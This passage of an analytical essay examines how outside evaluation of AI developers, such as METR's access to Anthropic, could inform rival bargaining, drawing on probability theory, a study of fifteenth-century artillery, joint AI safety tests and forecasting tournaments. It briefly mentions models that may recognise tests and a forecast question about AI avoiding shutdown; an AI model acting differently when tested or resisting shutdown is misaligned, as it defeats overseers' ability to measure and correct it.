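METR's later index estimate of 1.9 is too close to the threshold of 2 to establish which side the true speed-up is on. If 1.9 is the median, and the logarithm of the true figure follows a bell curve above it that matches the upper end of the confidence interval, there is about a 40% chance that the true speed-up exceeds 2. A company could honestly call 1.9 its best estimate, but readers told only that the figure was below 2 would not know there was a substantial chance that it was above.

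A developer's doubts can therefore be private information too. A rival with only the public report would have known that Anthropic's best guess was below 2, but not how seriously the company took the possibility that it was wrong. An inspector could close this gap by reading both versions, without running any tests.

The private report also supports the view that Anthropic shared some of the uncertainty. The company had less reason to hedge in a document it kept from the public, yet it expressed uncertainty there too. The evidence is imperfect because Anthropic may have expected outside evaluators to read the private version.

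The meaning of a factor of 2 also depends on the baseline. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as comparing the speed of research with what it would be without AI, while the policy compares progress with an earlier rate. If the rate of progress doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would have reached 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

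The earlier rate is also open to dispute. Anthropic may have been in a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. If its fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than its average from March 2024 to October 2025, the index estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. Rivals would have to agree on the baseline before they could use such a threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's published findings that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

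That wording satisfies the policy, which covers both observed and expected progress, but it makes the decision harder for an outsider to check. METR had seen Anthropic's forecasts, but the company redacted their details. A similar trigger in a treaty would take effect earlier than one based on observed progress, but a developer could lower its forecast to avoid it. Altering a year of test scores would be harder, at least if inspectors had recorded them as they came in.

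### From the May review to the November assessment

METR's reviews over the year show outsiders becoming more dependent on access. In May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's February risk report and objected mainly to the company's reasoning, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

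METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. Outsiders could get both kinds of evidence without reading the company's files.

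By autumn, the dispute was about how fast research was going inside Anthropic, which was hard to judge from public evidence. METR had complained in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. Its later assessment addressed that gap.

METR's level of access also affected what it could criticise. The February report drew heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the evaluators did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report. In the later review, METR could compare the public and private statements about the factor of 2 and judge the difference.

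### What access removed and what it left

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Even if that gap closed completely, the evaluators would still be as uncertain as Anthropic.

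The assessment closed much of the gap on some questions and little of it on others.

| Question | Public evidence | With access |
|---|---|---|
| Was there one jump or a lasting change? | Consistent with either | A lasting change is more plausible |
| Did faster growth in training computation cause it? | Hard to rule out | METR is confident that it did not |
| How large is the speed-up? | About 1.7, by the earlier index estimate | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
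| How much of it is due to AI? | Little to go on | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |
| Does it extend to open-ended work? | Unclear | Still unclear |

Statistics offers a simple way to think about the division. An outsider's uncertainty has two parts: what the developer's evidence would say, and how far the truth might lie from the developer's best estimate. If the two are independent, their variances add:

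total variance = variance that access can remove + variance that remains.

Suppose each part alone would give a standard deviation of 0.5 in the estimated speed-up. Together they give √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. Full access removes half the variance, but the standard deviation falls only from 0.71 to 0.5, so the range narrows by only 29%. An inspection can therefore reveal every secret and still leave a disappointingly wide range.

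Removing the secrets helps a treaty partner even if the range barely changes, because the partner no longer has to wonder whether the developer has a much stronger model in reserve or is secretly training on far more chips. In the bargaining example, this narrows the gap between the estimates that the better-informed side might privately hold. Once that gap is smaller than the combined losses from fighting, the other side no longer gains by risking a low offer.

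The partner still has to plan for the remaining range. Suppose two developers are level today, and one continues at the earlier rate while the other progresses r times as fast. After a year, the faster one leads by 12(r − 1) months of progress at the earlier rate. The lead is about 4 months if r is 1.3, 12 months if r is 2, and 24 months if r is 3. Reading more of the faster developer's files would not narrow the range much, so an agreement between the two has to be acceptable across the whole range or include a way to change its terms as the lead becomes clear.

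Some findings might alarm a rival more than not knowing them would. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A rival that believed this would expect its position to worsen quickly, which is the condition for Fearon's commitment problem. The rival also could not examine the analysis, because Anthropic had redacted it.

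The split between removable and remaining uncertainty comes from one company and concerns the average pace of its research. It may be different for a particular ability. If a developer has seen an unreleased model write a working exploit, for example, an inspector could learn the same fact from a log. METR may also have underestimated what Anthropic's staff knew, since some of their judgement is hard to convey in interviews. But the staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share, which suggests that METR would not have reached a precise answer even if it had learned more of what they knew.

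Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so future inspectors may find the remaining part larger.

### Access is not evidence

Evaluators may see everything they ask for and still produce little that a rival can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure useful results now that major AI companies have promised to give evaluators access. For example, METR had unusually good access for its assessment, but readers received its conclusions without most of the best evidence. METR itself wrote that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

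Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the material could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but also defended them on commercial grounds. Anthropic's reason creates a problem for a treaty, because the other party would be a developer or a state with developers of its own, and the company would have the most reason to withhold the evidence most likely to convince that party.

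The partner would therefore have to trust the evaluator's verdict. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that a developer's research is dangerously fast, and that an honest evaluator with full access would be right 80% of the time. If the evaluator reports that research is not dangerously fast, the partner's estimate falls from 50% to 20%. Now suppose the partner sees a 30% chance that the company has steered the evaluator into giving a reassuring verdict whatever the truth. The same report lowers its estimate only to

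(0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3) = 34%.

Several details of METR's arrangement would worry such a partner. Midway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. An agreement of the kind Dean and Larsen propose, which limits the share of computing power devoted to capabilities, would depend on that check.

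METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict of interest had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures are to METR's credit, but they show how much evaluators depend on the goodwill of the company they assess. A treaty would need inspectors whose access the developer could not withdraw.

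METR's findings are somewhat more credible because they are awkward for Anthropic, casting doubt on what the company told the public in August. A rival might still discount them, because a company preparing to sell shares can also benefit from a report that its research has doubled in speed.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would help a treaty partner most, because it could run them on its own models and see whether the results made sense.

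The partner would also need comparable information about both sides. METR's figures compare Anthropic with its own past, so they cannot show whether it is ahead of anyone. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. If METR eventually saw equivalent data at both companies, it could compare them without revealing either one's methods to the other. Each company would then have to decide how much to trust the comparison without being able to inspect the evidence behind it.

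## Whether common measurements bring estimates together

Even if METR one day compares OpenAI and Anthropic directly, the two companies will still have to interpret the results. A joint measurement narrows a disagreement only if both sides draw similar conclusions from it. Probability theory describes conditions in which they will, and others in which the same result moves their estimates further apart.

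### Why shared data usually helps

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main encouraging result in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Suppose two people watch the same endless series of observations, and neither completely rules out anything the other thinks possible. Even if they begin with very different probabilities, each can be certain at the outset that their predictions about the rest of the series will eventually become arbitrarily close.

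In the earlier example of repeated clashes, the gap between A's and B's estimates shrinks in this way, from 0.4 to 0.04 after 90 clashes. But if B had been certain that A could never win more than half of all clashes, B's estimate would have stayed at or below one half however many times A won.

The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement can take, and rival developers may see only a handful of results before they have to decide. It also covers only predictions of further observations, so two developers can agree on the likely score of the next test and still disagree about what the model can do.

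### One score, two readings

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz studied that second problem in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). In their model, people receive signals about a fact but are unsure how the signals relate to it. After enough signals, everyone knows exactly how often each kind occurs, yet they may disagree forever about what that frequency indicates. Even a tiny doubt about how the signals work can leave a large disagreement if people think extreme errors are unlikely but not vanishingly so. If their doubts follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme errors very improbable, a small doubt leaves only a small disagreement.

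In the earlier example, A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The two sides now test A's system together, and it gets a middling score.

A thinks the test understates ability because its software suits the system badly. A therefore expects a middling score 60% of the time from a strong system and 20% of the time from a weak one, which would usually do worse. B thinks the test measures ability accurately, so B expects a middling score 20% of the time from a strong system, which would usually score high, and 60% of the time from a weak one. When the system gets a middling score, A raises its estimate that the system is strong from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, and B lowers its own from 50% to 25%. A second test with different tasks gives another middling score, and their estimates move further apart.

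| Middling scores so far | A's estimate that the system is strong | B's estimate | Least that A will accept | Most that B will concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One | 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two | 90% | 10% | 0.56 | 0.44 |

After two tests, no settlement satisfies both sides, even though their predictions of the scores always match, as Blackwell and Dubins would expect. After the first test, for example, both put the chance of another middling score at 50%.

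The harm depends on who holds which view. If A took a middling score at face value and B feared that it understated A's strength, A would be willing to accept 0.3 and B would be willing to concede 0.7, making it easier to settle than before the test.

The rivals can also check the test by running it on older systems that both already know to be strong. Suppose each side is 90% confident in its own interpretation of a middling score. Without this check, one middling score for the new system would move A's estimate to 70% and B's to 30%. Now suppose three of the older systems get middling scores first. B then thinks A's interpretation is probably right, and when the new system also gets a middling score, the estimates are 75% and about 63%. The gap is about 12 percentage points instead of 40. This works only if the new system responds to the test as the older ones did, which is doubtful if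 it is better at recognising tests.

### News from Constantinople

There is some historical evidence that a public demonstration can help rivals agree. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Denis Tchaouchev's study of fifteenth-century artillery, *Learning When to Fight: Technological Diffusion and Frequency of Conflict in Medieval Europe* (2025), as showing that early uncertainty about cannon fuelled conflict and that battlefield demonstrations later reduced it. The study supports a narrower conclusion.

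By the early 1440s, gunsmiths could make cannon that reliably broke through castle walls, but many commanders doubted it. One treatise held that an attacker needed 248 cannon to capture a well-defended castle or city. In 1453 the Ottomans breached the walls of Constantinople, among the most formidable in Europe, with no more than 70. Their cannon were no better than those in western Europe, but they fired several at a single point and kept firing so the defenders could not repair the damage.

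Tchaouchev argues that the siege gave attackers and defenders a common basis for judging what cannon could do, so more defenders agreed to surrender. Attackers began to use their guns in negotiations. At Bamburgh Castle in 1464, the besiegers displayed their cannon and threatened to execute one of the garrison for every shot they had to fire at the walls.

To test the argument, Tchaouchev used the slow spread of the news. The first Greek refugees, for example, reached England only in 1455, much later than they reached Italy. If learning about cannon reduced sieges, the number should have fallen first in places closer to Constantinople. Tchaouchev collected records of 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463, each with at least two sources, and assigned them to Catholic dioceses. Tchaouchev measured closeness by the cost of the cheapest trade route, since news had to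 travel with people.

In the fullest version of the analysis, being one standard deviation closer to Constantinople reduced a diocese's sieges over the next five years by 94%, or about 0.9 sieges. Over ten years the reduction was 80%, or about one siege. The effect was strongest soon after 1453 and then faded, as one would expect once the news had reached everyone.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Without controls for politics and local conditions, the five-year reduction in sieges is only about 53%. With them, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of roughly a third to one of nearly 100%. The five-year estimate also rests on 73 of 669 dioceses, because the method compares each diocese with itself and cannot use those without a siege in the period.

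More importantly for bargaining theory, wars did not become rarer near Constantinople. Tchaouchev suggests that defenders who no longer trusted their walls went out to fight in the open, where slow and inaccurate cannon were less useful. If so, rivals could agree after the demonstration on how a siege would end but still disagree about who would win a battle. The study also cannot show that uncertainty had caused extra fighting earlier, because its data begin in 1443, more than a century after Europeans acquired cannon.

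Observers seem to have learned little from a less famous demonstration. French artillery helped to drive the English out of Normandy and Gascony between 1449 and 1453, but Tchaouchev finds no similar fall in sieges near either region. The English had captured several of the same places thirty years earlier with traditional methods, and France had recently gained a larger army and a powerful ally. Observers could therefore explain the French victories without giving the guns much credit. The same difficulty arises with AI tests when a sceptic can attribute a good score to leaked answers or unusually easy tasks.

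### Joint tests of AI models

Governments have begun to run AI tests together. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent answers that a supplied text did not support. They reported that small differences in method, and in how engineers had optimised the model to run, could affect the results.

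Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, where the institutes focused more on methodological problems than on scores. These exercises showed that institutes can find out why their results differ and agree on common procedures. They provide less evidence about rivals, because China was not a founding member and nobody's bargaining position depended on the scores.

METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026 gives an idea of how much such choices can affect a comparison between companies. According to METR, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose by only 11%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the ratio of Anthropic's figure to OpenAI's fell by 28%. The revision also shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Horizons grow about tenfold in a year at the first rate and about seventeenfold at the second. If one company had used the old tasks and its rival the new ones,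 they would have disagreed about both the gap between them and how quickly it might change.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors, tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published their findings that August. Each ran its own safety tests, with some of the other company's safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models made few false statements in one test of factual accuracy because they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

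The exchange showed that a company will publish results that favour a competitor. It was a weaker test of whether rivals interpret evidence the same way, because the two companies did not run a common set of tests, and OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for an exact comparison. They also studied mainly how the models behaved, which is a less sensitive subject between rivals than what the models could do. One developer might regard the models' refusals as sensible caution, while another might regard them as a defect.

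### Arguments that changed few minds

Forecasting studies provide more direct evidence about people who see the same arguments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, who had unusually good records of predicting world events. They exchanged arguments and could win prizes for persuasive ones. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AI experts' final median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The debate had done little to bring the two groups closer.

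A smaller project tried harder to find the source of such disagreements. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

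The participants also looked for questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close, on average, only about 5% of the gap. Much of their disagreement was about how quickly AI would change the world and how people would respond, which no single test could settle.

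These studies concern human extinction, so they may overstate how persistent disagreements about a model's present abilities are. Events can settle narrower questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which ended the disagreement and showed that both estimates had been far too low.

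People who already reason alike may respond to a new measurement in similar ways. After METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Previously, even the team member who expected the fastest progress had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. But these forecasters work closely together, so their agreement is weak evidence of what rivals would conclude.

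### A working week or two hours?

Within days of that forecast, other people were using new figures from OpenAI to argue almost the opposite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks that the company's staff give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

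METR's tests, by contrast, suggested that the best models could do tasks that take people about a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons of this kind with internal company data and concluded that the horizons are badly misleading. Naam used the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. An extrapolation from Epoch Capabilities Index scores gave 26.7 hours for the strongest models on 1 September. That was 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI's agents, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. When Naam matched the models more closely, the ratio was 33.

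Some of this gap comes from the choice of 80%. METR describes each model with two numbers, its 50% horizon h and a number β for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Then

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Fitting this curve to OpenAI's October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two bands, gives a β of about 0.66. At that value, the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon.

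| Estimate from OpenAI's figures | March | October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These estimates are rough because each curve is based on two numbers and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the same figures can support both sides, because the 50% horizon grows rapidly, only somewhat more slowly than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon grows very little.

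The curve is shallow partly because OpenAI's tasks vary so much in type. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. This variation makes length a weaker predictor of success. Some tasks may also be impossible for an agent at any length, perhaps because they depend on information it cannot get. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, OpenAI's October figures would imply a 50% horizon of nearly 6 hours on the rest.

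At the 50% level, a working week of 40 hours is still about 18 times as long as OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. But an hour of work means different things in the two sources. METR mostly times skilled contractors who, like new hires, have never seen the project. OpenAI's own researchers know their code and would finish the same work sooner. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR compared the two kinds of worker on a few problems in its own code, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. At those ratios, 40 contractor hours would be about 2 to 8 hours for an insider. The comparison covered few tasks, but it suggests that familiarity with the work could explain much of the gap.

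The tasks also differ. Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Companies can train models on such tasks through reinforcement learning, which Newsroom America notes is harder to apply where success is poorly defined. METR has also found that models score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than they do on automatic checks. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an 18-fold gap would not contradict its measurements.

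OpenAI's figures depend on staff decisions that METR does not have to allow for, such as which tasks to delegate to agents. If staff hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement. If they keep the most difficult parts for themselves, it will overstate how well agents could do the whole job. Staff may also step in before an agent has time to recover from a mistake. The Rundown AI points out that the success charts in OpenAI's previous report, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

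Naam is therefore right that a 40-hour horizon does not mean an agent can replace an employee for a week. METR gives the same warning on its website. This is an argument against a common interpretation of the horizons and against forecasts that rely on it, but it does not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly.

METR's kind of test is more informative for a rival worried about cyberattack, because an attacker can check at once whether an exploit works and try again if it fails. OpenAI's figures are a better guide to how much agents speed up a competitor's research. Two developers who disagreed about the gap could jointly time insiders and contractors on a sample of tasks that their staff had delegated. They could then score the agents' work both by computer and by human judges, to find out how much of the gap comes from familiarity and how much from scoring.
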